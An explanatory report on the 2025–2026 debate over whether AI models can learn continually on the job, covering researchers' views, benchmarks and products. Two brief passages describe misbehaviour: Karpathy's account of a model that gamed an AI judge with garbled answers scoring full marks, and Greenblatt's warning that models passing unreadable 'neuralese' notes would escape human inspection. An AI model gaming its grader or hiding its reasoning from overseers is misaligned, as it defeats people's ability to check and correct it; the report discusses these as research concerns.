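| Sholto Douglas | Researcher at Anthropic | By January 2026 | A satisfying solution in 2026 |

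### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy told Patel that an AI agent should be something you would hire in place of an employee or an intern. He said the agents of 2025 fell short because they weren't intelligent enough, handled too few kinds of input, used computers badly and forgot what people told them. He thought fixing these problems would take about a decade, an estimate he based on intuition from some 15 years of watching predictions in the field turn out right or wrong. He gave no separate date for continual learning, so his estimate is weak evidence of when anyone will solve that problem.

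Transformer reported that Karpathy thought the field was just "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning, but the transcript doesn't support this. He had described the shift from training on human examples to reinforcement learning, and he expected the next major update to let models review their own work. He then added, "I think we need three or four or five more, something like that." He was apparently counting updates on that scale, each of which could involve many papers, and he didn't say they would solve continual learning. He said the work on human examples had taken two to three years. At that pace, three to five updates in succession would take 6 to 15 years, which fits his estimate of a decade much better than a handful of papers does.

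Karpathy wants a new algorithm because reinforcement learning wastes most of the information in an attempt. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem a hundred times and gets it right three times. Training then reinforces every token in those three attempts, including any wrong turns. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would go back over the solution and decide which parts had worked. If the finance manager's assistant learned only from whether the directors accepted a report, acceptance would reinforce a confusing table as much as a clear summary.

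When he spoke, papers had started to appear on models that review their work and train on the results. He mentioned one from Google that he had seen the day before, but he couldn't quite recall its name. He said he was reading only the abstracts and hadn't seen anyone show convincingly that the idea worked at the scale of a frontier lab, though the labs might have private results. He gave no clearer verdict on methods like SEAL.

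He also described two obstacles facing any such method. One is that a model's writing is much less varied than it looks. He joked that ChatGPT knows only about three jokes. Each of a model's reflections on a chapter looks reasonable by itself, but ten of them are nearly identical, and a model that keeps training on them gets worse. SEAL trained on such material and still improved, so the problem doesn't prevent a single useful update. But Zweiger and colleagues stopped after two rounds of reinforcement learning, and their longest chain of updates covered eight passages, which is too short to reveal a slow decline.

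The other obstacle is grading tasks that have no answer key, for which developers sometimes use a language model as the judge. Karpathy recalled a training run in which the student model seemed to have solved all of mathematics. Its answers began sensibly and then trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", but the judge gave them full marks. Developers can train the judge to reject such answers, but the new judge will have other blind spots. Karpathy thought this kind of training might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. An assistant that graded its own reports and updated every day would pass 100 updates within half a year.

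Karpathy thinks developers will probably still be training giant neural networks by gradient descent in ten years. He once rebuilt a 1989 network for recognising handwritten digits and found that 33 years of better algorithms halved its error. To reduce the error further, he needed ten times as much data and much more computation. If progress continues this way, on-the-job learning will need several improvements, including a better method of updating weights.

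He also doubted that automated research would shorten the wait. While writing nanochat, a compact program that builds a ChatGPT-like model from start to finish, he found coding agents of little use. They kept treating his unusual code as ordinary code and tried to put back a standard component he had deliberately left out. New research requires code nobody has written before, and he told Patel that the agents' weakness at writing such code was why his timelines were longer. He was judging the tools of autumn 2025, and better tools could overturn this part of his argument sooner than the rest.

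### Sutskever's fifteen-year-old

Sutskever sees poor generalization as the main difficulty. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he considers more fundamental than any flaw in reinforcement learning. Patel distinguished two parts of this gap, that people need much less data and that they are much easier to teach. A junior researcher can learn from Sutskever by reading his code and hearing how he thinks, without a prepared series of graded exercises.

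Evolution might account for some of this. Sutskever suspects that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had seen very little of the world. But people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them for. He infers that people have a better method of learning as well as a better starting point. The inference is plausible but not conclusive, since mathematics may draw on much older abilities such as language and spatial reasoning.

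Sutskever's example of good learning is a teenager who can drive after about ten hours of practice. The teenager can tell how badly the drive is going without anyone scoring each turn, and Sutskever attributes this to a value function that is remarkably hard to fool. SEAL has nothing comparable without its answer key, and the judge Karpathy described was very easy to fool.

Sutskever thinks the terms "AGI" and "pretraining" have led people to picture a finished mind that can do every job on release. By that standard, he says, humans aren't AGIs either, because they lack most knowledge and rely on continual learning. He would rather build "a superintelligent 15-year-old", a very able student who knows little and becomes a programmer or a doctor by doing the work. On this view, learning on the job is part of what superintelligence means, which goes further than Patel's first premise.

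Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, in 5 to 20 years, or between about 2030 and 2045. Patel's even-odds date of 2032 falls near the early end of that range. Sutskever also said that what companies were doing would "go some distance and then peter out". He softened this three days after the interview, clarifying that scaling will keep bringing improvements but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

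He wouldn't say what the missing principle is, citing commercial secrecy, so nobody can check how far the four proposals are from it. He also had a stake in the answer, having raised $3 billion for a company that he said differs mainly in its technical approach. None of the four papers aimed to make a model learn as much as a person does from a few remarks. SEAL comes nearest, because its self-edits spell out what a passage only implies.

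Sutskever's account of how breakthroughs happen is more favorable to the proposals. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he co-developed, was trained on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. An idea can therefore be important even if it has only been tested in small experiments. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard only after people had confirmed it with more and more computing power, and Sutskever agreed. Nobody has yet confirmed Hope or the end-to-end version of test-time training in this way.

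### The case that present methods are nearly enough

Amodei's optimistic statement of August 2025 is a single sentence, quoted by Transformer, in which he mentioned "some evidence" that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed, without describing it. Anthropic may well have had unpublished results, but outsiders can't give them much weight.

Patel interviewed Amodei again in 2026 and spent about 17 minutes on whether continual learning is necessary. According to the commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei mostly stood by his prediction of a data centre full of geniuses within a few years, and possibly that same year. This suggests that he considers on-the-job learning either unnecessary or close.

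Douglas went further, predicting in Transformer's report that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. An assistant that reliably remembers a manager's preferences might meet his standard for "satisfying" and still fall far short of Patel's video editor. He and Bricken had also told Patel to expect agents that could reliably do someone's taxes by the end of 2026, well before Patel's even-odds date of 2028.

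In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Lambert (2025) disputes what Patel is asking for. He calls the problem "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle so attractive that researchers can't leave it alone even when they don't need to solve it. He thinks language-model systems will keep learning, but not as people do, just as they already reason in their own way. He compares AI to aviation, where engineers stopped copying birds long ago, and says the industry is now trying to get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to the Boeing 737 as fast as it can. He had noticed ChatGPT's memory feature getting much better at picking up what he wanted, and thought this would start to seem magical with the more powerful models he expected over the following 18 months.

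A reply in the comments at Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, shows a narrower disagreement with Patel than the essay suggests. In the reply, which is evidently Lambert's, he concedes that the learner Patel describes would be a better AI, but asks whether that matters if it is 20 years away. So Lambert could accept Patel's third and fourth premises, that no known weight update supplies on-the-job learning and that finding one will take years. He rejects the second, that context can't supply such learning. He also thinks today's systems already count as AGI, so part of his disagreement with Patel's timeline is about what "AGI" means.

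The line Transformer quotes from Mowshowitz makes a separate point from Lambert's, although Transformer presents Mowshowitz as agreeing with him. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz argues that models stuck at roughly their 2025 level, with no continual learning, would still transform the economy. Firms would gradually reorganise work around what the models can do, whereas Patel pictures them looking for a replacement for each employee. This claim about economic effects is compatible with AGI being decades away, and Mowshowitz says that continual learning isn't solved yet.

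His better argument is that almost nobody puts as much effort into preparing an AI system for a single job as goes into training a person. Many employees lose money for their employer for years, and an American doctor needs four years of medical school and a residency after college. Mowshowitz thinks a firm that made a comparable effort could build a specialised model with its own tools that refers unfamiliar cases to a supervisor, as a junior employee would. This probably works for large, stable jobs. But Patel's biologist makes a hundred small judgements a day that are specific to her laboratory, and she would have to pay to retrain the model whenever the work changed.

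Mowshowitz said he would be inclined to bet against Patel's dates for both taxes and human-like learning on the job. He guessed that resolving Patel's complaints would take "One Weird Trick", or perhaps ten such tricks working together, and that the result wouldn't look exactly like human learning.

### Learning without changing the weights

Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* gives the clearest account of how context might replace weight updates. It imagines a model that can hold months of work in its window and spends idle hours forming connections between recent events and older ones, which researchers call sleep-time compute. The finance manager's assistant might work like this:

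1. During the day, software records every draft, every edit the manager makes and every message.
2. Overnight, the model reads the record and rewrites its notes. It might notice that the directors queried staff costs in three consecutive quarters.
3. In the morning, the software loads the notes, with as much of the original record as fits.
4. Long before any of this, the developer has trained the model by reinforcement learning on chains of sessions, rewarding it when later sessions go well. The model has therefore had practice in deciding what to write down and in using what it finds.

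The assistant's weights stay fixed while it works at the firm. *Prosaic Continual Learning* treats the assistant's notes as functionally the same as compaction, since in both cases a model writes compressed information for a later instance of itself. Labs already train models to do this well so that they can finish long tasks, and that training could also improve their memory. The essay predicts that this substitute for continual learning will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

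Keeping the whole record would take a lot of memory. At 50,000 tokens a day, six months of work comes to about 6.25 million tokens. At the 320 kilobytes per token that Patel cited for Llama 3, one user's history would fill 2 terabytes, the memory of 25 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 processors. If engineers reduced the storage a hundredfold, it would fit on one. Notes reduce it much further by leaving things out, so the disagreement is about whether the omissions matter. Epoch AI responds that far larger context windows would leave room for much fuller notes, and that the model could use a great deal of computation on them.

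Patel raised the idea in step 4 with Karpathy, suggesting that if training covered many sessions, a model might learn by itself to write to an external memory or even fine-tune itself. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because a model starts from the same point whenever its context window is empty. Notes partly address this, because the window is no longer empty once the software loads them. But Karpathy expects AI to need both a very long working memory and the sleep-like step that moves its contents into the weights.

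The limited evidence favours him. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues state that in-context learning adapts a model quickly and with little compute, but typically can't match the gains from updating its weights. They add that these updates can cause forgetting and loss of plasticity, and they see no good reason to restrict a model to one kind of learning.

Users report mixed experiences with relying on stored context. One commenter at Interconnects, a self-employed consultant, keeps all his files in one place and runs more than ten copies of Claude Code on them. He dictates his thoughts for up to an hour at a time and keeps the raw words, because changes of mind carry useful information. To his astonishment, the system sometimes connects a current project with an unrelated one. Jessy Lin thought this kind of unprompted association might need learning in the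 weights. Another commenter objected that after a month of daily conversation on a deep topic, a model recalls some of what was said but works no better than a new copy. A third compared saved memories to an amnesiac's very long diary and wondered whether a personal LoRA could hold what nobody writes down. None of them compared stored context with learning in the weights under controlled conditions.

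### Back to the saxophone

The mechanism changes most of the conditions in Patel's saxophone analogy. The next student would receive recordings of every earlier attempt along with the teacher's instructions, and would have spent years practising how to learn from such files, but she still wouldn't have played the saxophone herself.

This hardly matters for lessons about style, such as those in Patel's co-written essays, because the model could already write in many styles and only had to learn which one he wanted.

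The saxophone stands for skills that people learn through practice and that examples don't convey. Mowshowitz's answer was to have a computer program operate a robot, which in effect stores the skill in software instead of in the notes or the weights. Similarly, the finance assistant could write a script that converts every date to the firm's financial year and works perfectly in every later session. But the assistant couldn't write a script for holding a director's attention, because nobody can specify the steps.

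Step 4 has to cover what remains, and the data for it are scarce. A commenter on Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* considers learning through long context "super plausible", but takes from his argument that a model trained only to imitate people is unlikely to pick up how they learn, because they mostly leave no written trace of it. For example, a video editor's finished videos are on the internet without a record of how her judgement gradually changed. Developers would have to produce the missing experience through reinforcement learning on tasks that resemble months of employment, with some reliable way of scoring the result.

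Greenblatt thought it very plausible that better continual learning would build on in-context learning. He also mentioned the possibility that models would pass information forward as internal numbers, sometimes called "neuralese", instead of words. Notes in that form could carry things that no one can put into a sentence, but people couldn't read them, and he warned that this would greatly increase the risk of misalignment.

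Text can therefore replace much of what Patel's editors learn about his preferences, and software can replace some of their skill. The claim that context will replace the rest is a forecast about training methods that no one has demonstrated on close to six months of work.

### Lampinen on the problems that remain

Andrew Lampinen, who has worked at Google DeepMind and studies learning in people and machines, thinks the field spent years on what turned out to be the wrong problems. In a May 2026 post for Infinite Faculty, he argues that large pretrained models have made catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity much less serious, without eliminating either.

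His main evidence is that commercial models work after being trained in several stages. A developer trains a model on internet text, then on more selective material, then on examples of good answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. If each stage badly damaged the results of the one before, the procedure would fail.

Size is part of the explanation. In wider networks, the gradients for different tasks overlap less, so training on one task mostly changes weights that the other doesn't depend on. In the toy example of forgetting, each task used one shared weight and one of its own, and learning task B lowered task A's answer from 10 to 7.5. If each task instead has nine weights of its own alongside the shared one, training on task A sets all ten of its weights to 1. Task B's answer then starts at 1 when it should be 0, and training corrects this by lowering its ten weights by 0.1 each.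 The shared weight falls to 0.9, so task A's answer drops only to 9.9.

Pretraining also reduces forgetting, and Lampinen reports that the benefit grows with scale. For loss of plasticity, he points to common techniques that keep a network's weights and activations within a moderate range. He also cites researchers who blame the abrupt switches between tasks in laboratory tests. A job that changes gradually might reduce plasticity less.

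Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models may instead forget more. The success of commercial training also doesn't show what happens after release. Developers choose the order of the training stages and often mix old data with new, whereas a customer's corrections arrive one at a time, in whatever order they come up. Lin and colleagues' trivia test resembled that situation, and ordinary fine-tuning did very badly on it, but their model was small. Nobody has yet published results from the same test on a frontier model.

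Lampinen considers cumulative learning the real problem. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster (forward transfer) and may understand the earlier ones better (backward transfer). Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks but still don't learn an unfamiliar field as efficiently or reliably as that experience should allow. They often pick up a new task well within the context window, but no one has a general method for making them retain what they learned beyond it.

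He sees two ways forward. In one, existing methods may be enough if a system combines them by writing notes and inferences, retrieving them when they are useful, and later training them into its weights. The main barriers would then be practical, such as the cost of frequent updates and of separate weights for each user, and they should shrink as smaller models become more capable. Jessy Lin told Sequoia Capital that she also expects context engineering and learning in the weights to be combined. In a 2026 talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Stephanie Chan suggested another reason to combine them. If a model can infer from its context which task it is doing, training can target the weight update to that task. The assistant could then learn that the April date applies to one firm without changing what it believes about other firms' calendars.

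Lampinen thinks AI may instead need a more basic change, removing the sharp boundary between the present context and everything before it. Today's models learn one way inside the context window and a completely separate way in their weights. The brain also has several learning systems, but their timescales overlap, and connections between neurons can change over anything from milliseconds to a lifetime.

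He named none of the four proposals, so the following comparison is an inference from his account.

| Proposal | What it addresses in Lampinen's account | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | The boundary between context and weights, because the weights change during reading | Carrying a lesson beyond the present text |
| Memory layers | Forgetting, by confining each update to a few slots | Whether old lessons make new ones easier |
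| Nested learning | The boundary again, by adding update speeds between the two extremes, and forgetting | Whether slow blocks build up general skill over months |
| SEAL | Turning a text into further inferences and training on them | Forgetting, and learning without an answer key |

If Lampinen is right, sparse memory fine-tuning addresses the problem that scale is already reducing, so it matters less to the timeline debate, though it is still useful to anyone who wants to run many small updates cheaply. Nested learning best fits his more radical suggestion because its blocks cover a range of timescales. SEAL fits the first path, and Pari and his colleagues ran into the same costs that Lampinen expects to fall.

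Lampinen also doubts that continual learning is strictly necessary for any given goal. A mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model, but models have lately appeared to produce new mathematical insights anyway. This supports Mowshowitz's view that AI could have very large effects before it can learn continually. The argument applies less to Patel's video editor, whose job is largely to learn what one person and one audience want.

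None of the main experiments on the four proposals measured whether a model learns its tenth task faster because it learned the previous nine. The closest result comes from a side experiment by Akyürek and colleagues, in which sharing one adapter across a set of mostly verbal tasks helped. But the model trained on all of those tasks together, not one after another as an employee would.

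## The tests that would change each side's mind

By late 2026, several groups had measured whether experience with earlier tasks helps an AI system with later ones. Their results bear on most of the tests that could change minds in this debate. Patel stated his tests as bets with dates. The other tests are inferred from what a researcher says is missing, or from what we would expect to see if a position were correct.

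| Test | Where it comes from | What passing it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| After six months, a hired AI knows the work as well as a person would | Patel's even-odds bet for 2032 | Some method supplies on-the-job learning |
| An AI does a small firm's taxes from start to finish | Patel's even-odds bet for 2028 | Models can handle long computer tasks, with or without learning |
| AIs judge their own work reliably and learn much more from each piece of feedback | Inferred from the two weaknesses Greenblatt named; he set no thresholds | Reinforcement learning can work much as human practice does |
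| A system gathers its own training data and works out what problem it faces | Inferred from Bing Liu's requirements | Learning no longer depends on people to prepare it |
| One of the four proposals keeps its advantage in a frontier model | Inferred from complaints that Hope was tested only in small models | A known weight update may be enough |
| A model with frozen weights does jobs that last for months | Inferred from the views of Lambert and Mowshowitz | Most jobs don't need this learning, or text can supply it |

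### Scoring improvement

Ordinary benchmarks can't settle these questions, because a model starts each problem with no memory of the last. In his 2026 talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that running the same problems in a row wouldn't help, since they have nothing in common for a model to learn. He presented a benchmark meant to fix this.

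*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) describes six sequences of tasks, each with hidden regularities that a system can discover only by doing the work. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the table names and some column formats change, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

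Each system goes through the tasks twice, once keeping its memory and once with a reset before every question. The benchmark then computes

gain = (r<sub>kept</sub> − r<sub>reset</sub>) / (r<sub>max</sub> − r<sub>reset</sub>)

where r<sub>kept</sub> and r<sub>reset</sub> are the average scores with and without memory, and r<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible score. Suppose an agent leaves 20 per cent of its queries unused when it starts afresh and 60 per cent when it remembers, with a maximum of 100. Its gain is 40/80, or 50 per cent, meaning that it made half the improvement open to it. A brilliant model that learned nothing along the way would have a gain of zero.

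These are some of the results, averaged over all six sequences:

| How the system remembers | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole record in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which compacts long sessions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Keeps the whole record in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
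| Keeps the whole record in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Keeps the whole record in context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | $7.60 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Writes its own notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Keeps the whole record in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15.20 |

All of these systems have frozen weights, so the table directly measures how much stored text can improve performance. Stored text helped somewhat, which counts against the strongest reading of premise 2, but the best system still missed about three quarters of the available improvement. Most of the learning came from a few sequences. The best system clearly improved at forecasting sales and mapping radio channels, but it gained very little in poker, in an unfamiliar codebase or in a set of epidemiological studies.

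Asawa and colleagues emphasise that keeping the full record beat the dedicated memory systems. The table supports a weaker claim, because Mem0 did as well as the full record when both used GPT-5.4, and Claude Code scored within the margin of error of the leader. But the notepad and the playbook did badly, which counts against the idea that well-kept notes can replace learning in the weights.

Stronger models did not reliably learn better. Gemini 3 Flash, the cheaper of Google's two models, gained more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the gap was too large to be noise. If scale alone were going to produce on-the-job learning, Pro should have gained more.

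### Quicker starts without better finishes

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison for machine-learning research, the job that matters most to Kokotajlo's forecast. An agent gets a data set and 30 minutes to build the best predictor it can, then moves on to a related problem. One copy of the agent keeps its files and conversation history between problems, while another starts each problem from scratch. The paper tests five agents, including ones built on Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

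Keeping the history helped all five find good solutions sooner. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents with memory led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose slightly worse final solutions with memory than without it.

How much quicker starts would affect forecasts depends on the job. They would help to automate AI research, because a research group that reaches the same result in less time can run more experiments. But Patel's video editor has to produce better videos in the sixth month than in the first, so producing videos of the same quality faster wouldn't satisfy Patel.

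The lead may simply have disappeared because the tasks left little room for better final answers. Agents using Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol already scored about 80 out of 100 without memory. Most of the comparisons also rest on a single pair of runs.

On the artificial problems, where the researchers controlled what the tasks had in common, the advantage for four of the five agents was larger on every later task than on the first. One would expect this pattern from cumulative learning, though the stream contained only five tasks.

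### Six months as an employee

The hired AI in Patel's bet is still hypothetical. He said in November 2026 that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor, and no published benchmark tests a system over anything close to six months in one job.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is the nearest in content. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each a sequence of five assignments in one role. In one task, a chip engineer compares an old processor design with a newer version, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, gets them through a security review and writes a notice for customers. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and a submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items.

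Claude Code with Opus 5 did best. Allowed one revision after feedback, it passed 47.7 per cent of all 600 assignments and finished 28 of the 120 ladders. The share of ladders still unbroken fell from 86 per cent after the first assignment to 23 per cent after the fifth. Most of that fall comes from the rule that one failure ends a ladder, rather than from the agent getting worse as the work goes on. Of the assignments it reached, the agent passed 86 per cent at the first level and then 66, 69, 85 and 70 per cent at the next four.

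Those rates show neither steady improvement nor steady decline, and they are hard to interpret. Later assignments have longer checklists, which lowers the rate, but the agent reaches them only in ladders that suit it, which raises it. Isolating learning would require running the same agent with its memory wiped before each task, as the exam's designers say. Without that run, 47.7 per cent is a useful measure of how well the agent does professional work, but not of how much it learned.

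The grading adds some uncertainty. An AI evaluator agreed with human graders on 96.9 per cent of checklist items. If its disagreements were random, it would match the humans on all 27 items of an average assignment only about 42 per cent of the time. The real effect on the scores must be smaller, or Opus 5 could not have passed so many first assignments. Still, small differences between agents may mean little.

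The test is also short by Patel's standard. The agent spent about 59 hours in total on 120 unrelated tasks, and a person who had worked that many hours in a new job would still be in the second week.

Patel's tax bet has more time left, though the end of 2026, the date Douglas and Bricken gave, is close. The exam covers some of the same skills, since it includes finance work and makes agents use simulated email and shared drives. An agent that finishes fewer than a quarter of the ladders probably can't be trusted to do taxes unsupervised.

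### Judging work and using feedback

Greenblatt's two quantities are easier to observe than Patel's employee. The exam provides some evidence on the first, self-verification, because each agent decides when its work is ready to submit. In one run, agents could submit each assignment only once. In another, an agent that failed learned which category of requirement it had missed, but not the specific fault, and could try again.

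The second arrangement raised the number of ladders Claude Sonnet 5 completed from 8 to 23. Sonnet 5 had submitted its work without noticing the problem, so it could often do the work once someone told it roughly where to look. Part of the increase may come from having a second try. The median improvement across all 17 systems was much smaller, at 5.3 percentage points in assignments passed, which suggests that a hint alone would not fix most failures.

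Sample efficiency looks worse. Asawa described a model that forecast sales too high, lowered its forecast after feedback, and was then told that the new figure was too low. A person would try something in between, but the model returned to its original forecast, apparently no longer taking the first piece of feedback into account. In the epidemiology tasks, a system with a notepad dismissed relevant material as belonging to "a different study schema that doesn't apply here".

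These are anecdotes from one set of models, but Greenblatt's claim was about a trend. Testing it would require repeating the benchmark on successive models to see whether the gain rises. A human score would also help. Experts confirmed that the tasks in *Continual Learning Bench* were learnable, but the results include no human baseline, so it is unclear whether a gain of 25 per cent is a third of what a person would achieve or nearly all of it.

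### Finding the problem

Liu asked for a system that gathers its own data and identifies what it is trying to solve. *Continual Learning Exam* offers a scale for this, with five tiers:

1. Fixed rules determine what the agent learns from and how it stores the lesson.
2. The agent makes those decisions itself, within a familiar kind of task.
3. It adapts its way of learning to unfamiliar fields without a new procedure from people.
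4. It designs its own investigations of a research problem that someone has given it.
5. It chooses the research problems.

The exam's designers place current products such as Codex and Claude Cowork on the first tier and see signs of the second. Meeting Liu's full requirement seems to take at least the third tier, and part of the fifth if identifying the problem includes deciding that one exists.

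In the study by Qin and colleagues, the agents choose which experiments to run, so in a narrow sense they gather their own data. But people supply the problem and the measure of success. The finance manager's assistant would have to notice, without being asked, that the directors had stopped reading after the second page.

### The same result in a much larger model

The published experiments on the four proposals used models of at most about 8 billion weights, and none of the new benchmarks tests the proposals in larger models. Asawa and colleagues assessed the experiments on three of the proposals, but not the methods themselves. They list end-to-end test-time training, sparse memory fine-tuning and SEAL among methods that researchers have judged by prediction error, by inserted facts, or by accuracy after training on a supplied set. They call these measures "proxies" that don't directly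 test whether a system improves through its work.

They left weight-updating methods out of their first evaluation and hope that other researchers will add them. But the tasks are too hard for a weak model to make real progress on. Even with an excellent way of learning, a 3-billion-weight model might score zero both with and without memory. The proposals exist in small models, so a frontier lab, or someone with the money to retrain a large open model, would have to apply them to a model large enough for the test.

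Asawa favours methods that change the weights. He suspects that researchers are committing a sunk-cost fallacy by adding continual learning to models not designed for it, because those are the models they have. If he is right, proposals that prepare a model for continual learning during its original training are more likely to succeed than those that fine-tune a finished one. The first group includes end-to-end test-time training and Lin's version of memory layers. The second includes SEAL and the memory that was added late and learned little from medical questions. He presents his suspicion as a hypothesis, and his benchmark has not yet tested it.

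### What reached the market

Two predictions fell due in 2026: Patel's, that labs would release something they called continual learning, and Douglas's, of a satisfying solution.

The closest match to Patel's wording came from the start-up Datawizz (2026), which in January launched Continuous Learning, a product for companies that run small specialised models. It turns records of how a model is used into training data. When a support worker edits a suggested reply, the model is trained to prefer the edited version, and a ticket that a customer reopens counts as a failure. The edits are much the same signal as the finance manager's rewrites. Datawizz then trains an update and tests it against recent traffic before release. But the company's announcement contains no measurements, and its customers decide how often to retrain, so the learning is not really continuous.

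Cursor has gone further by training Composer, its own coding model, with reinforcement learning on the work of agents in production. These updates change the model's weights after release, as often as every five hours. But the training pools the experience of many programmers, so it doesn't give one firm a model that has learned that firm's habits.

Microsoft, which trains its own models, came close to fulfilling Patel's prediction in November with what Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, called "continuous improvement" for agents. That label doesn't imply that any weights change, because software can also improve continuously through better notes or tools. Patel was roughly right about the marketing, and his more important claim, that the first versions would fall well short of a human learner, has held up so far.

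Judging by the public evidence, Douglas's prediction has not come true. Effective continual learning requires turning records of everyday work into useful training examples and keeping the model's general abilities intact, and no publicly known effort to update a model's weights while it is in use does both well enough. The benchmark results from October and November also count against the prediction. However, Douglas never defined "satisfying", and a lab could have better methods that it hasn't released.

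A lab might have good reasons to hold back models that keep learning. In June 2025, Patel assumed that competition would push labs to release even a broken early version. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, described an opposing pressure in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. He said companies trust a model because its weights don't change, so what worked yesterday still works today, whereas a model that kept learning could behave differently for each user. He was commenting on Nested Learning, which he thought did not resolve forgetting but could be a step towards models that learn slowly, as people do. The lack of a product is therefore weaker evidence for premise 3 than it would be if labs released everything they could build.

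### Longer tasks, larger revenues

The skeptics' case would weaken most if frozen models began to do long jobs. METR tracks something close to this by estimating the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave 214 minutes for GPT-5, a model from August 2025. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

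Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, which is six doublings from 16 hours. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that the horizon doubles about every four months. At that pace, models would reach six-month tasks in spring 2028. At the slower pace METR found for 2019 to 2025, about seven months per doubling, they would reach them in autumn 2029.

METR itself gives reasons not to rely on such a projection. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The measurements are also based on a 50 per cent success rate, which would be too low for an employee in most jobs.

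The larger problem is that the horizon measures how long a single assigned project a model can finish. A model with a 1,000-hour horizon could finish a six-month project, but Patel's editor makes one short video after another, and he is valuable because the later ones are better. The growth of task horizons is therefore good evidence against Greenblatt's version of the bottleneck in 2025, which was that agents got confused and couldn't match three hours of human work. It is weaker evidence against premise 1, except for jobs that consist of large, well-specified projects, which may include AI research.

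Revenue has also grown faster than Patel expected. His December essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast predicted hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, along with significant progress on continual learning. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In September, Axios put OpenAI's near $70 billion, also citing unnamed sources. Both figures are unaudited and scaled up from a recent period to a full year. If they are roughly correct, the two companies' combined annualized revenue was about $135 billion, and most of the growth came before any lab had shown the progress Patel expected to accompany it.

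This supports Mowshowitz's claim that models without continual learning could transform the economy. Patel can reply that he was describing what it takes to replace workers. He wrote that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and if the total is $30 trillion, $135 billion is less than 0.5% of it. Firms may be buying AI tools for their employees, in which case revenue could grow much more without AI automating any jobs. Revenue is evidence against premise 1 only when firms pay for AI instead of a worker, and company totals don't separate the two kinds of spending.

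### One record, two readings

Patel summed up the disagreement in December by saying that models had become impressive as quickly as forecasters with short timelines expected, but useful only as quickly as the skeptics expected. He also defended moving the goalposts. If someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that his idea of what such work requires had been too narrow. Revising his idea after a surprise is reasonable, but he could do the same after any result his critics might cite.

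The optimists can also interpret results to fit their view. A 25 per cent gain on a benchmark is a failure to someone who expected an AI that could do an employee's job, but a promising start to someone who expected no gain from a model with frozen weights. Optimists can assume that next year's agents will fix any weakness in this year's. When Kokotajlo replied to Patel in June 2025, he had already moved his median date for an intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 since writing his scenario, but his reasoning had not changed.

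The most notable change of mind in 2026 was Patel's. He came to expect superintelligence by 2030 because of AI's progress in mathematics and AI research, not because of any of these tests or because models had begun to learn on the job. Forecasters who expect automated researchers to find the missing method can predict short timelines before it has been found.

A test whose result neither side could explain away would need three copies of the same frontier model in the same job. The six-month trial compares only a frozen copy with an updating one, so it can't show whether the job requires any learning. To check this, a third copy should start every day from nothing. Judges would compare each copy's final month of work with that of a new human employee, without knowing which was which. Before the trial began, both sides would have to agree on what counts as equal performance and how much computation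 each copy may use.

| What matches the human employee after six months | What the result counts against |
|---|---|
| The copy that starts afresh every day | Premise 1, for this job: it didn't depend on learning |
| The frozen copy with notes, but not the one that starts afresh | Premise 2: text supplied the learning |
| Only the copy that updates its weights | Premise 3: a known update supplied it |
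| None of them | Nothing in premises 1 to 3 |

A trial in one job would not be enough, since a skeptic could call that job unusual, as Mowshowitz did with podcasting. Trials in a dozen different jobs would be harder to dismiss. No such trial could test premise 4, that a method will take years to find, because a failure this year is weak evidence about next year.

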